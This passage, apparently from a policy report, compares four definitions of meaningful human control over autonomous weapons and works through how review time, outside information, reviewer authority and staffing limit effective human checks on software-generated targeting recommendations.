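DiNapoli compares four definitions of meaningful human control. They come from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers who want limits on robot weapons; the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank; the advocacy group Article 36; and the ICRC. They differ on what the person needs:

| Definition | Time | Information | Ability to intervene |
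|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | Enough to deliberate on the target and likely harm | Full awareness of the target area | Rapid means to suspend or abort the attack |
| CNAS, 2015 | Not specified | Enough to judge whether the attack is lawful | Not required |
| Article 36, 2016 | Timely judgement and action | Accurate information on the technology, context and intended outcome | Potential for timely intervention |
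| ICRC, 2017 | Limits on how long the weapon operates | Enough to understand the weapon and its surroundings | Supervision and the ability to intervene |

The time allowed for checking a decision has to match its difficulty. Five seconds may be enough to confirm that a radar track is moving at missile speed, but not to find out what a building is used for. If there is no time for a useful check, people have to set limits in advance on where the system operates and what it may attack.

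Some of the information has to come from outside the machine. Central Command's greater use of public sources after Minab helps, provided that staff have time to consult them.

Reviewers also need the authority to enforce their rejections. An analyst who finds an error may still fail to stop the strike if a commander can bypass the warning without giving a reason. Superiors who demand a daily number of targets weaken that authority, because each rejection then counts against the reviewer. A force could require a written reason from anyone who overrules a rejection, which would slow urgent attacks but leave a record others could learn from.

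None of the four definitions in the table mentions staffing, although it determines how much time each decision gets. Suppose a useful review takes 90 seconds and the software produces 200 recommendations an hour. Reviewing them all would take five hours of work every hour. In Clare's model, people become less effective when they are busy more than 70% of the time. To stay within that limit, the unit would need eight reviewers on each shift. With two, it would have to cut the output to 56 recommendations an hour or let most of the 200 through without a useful review.
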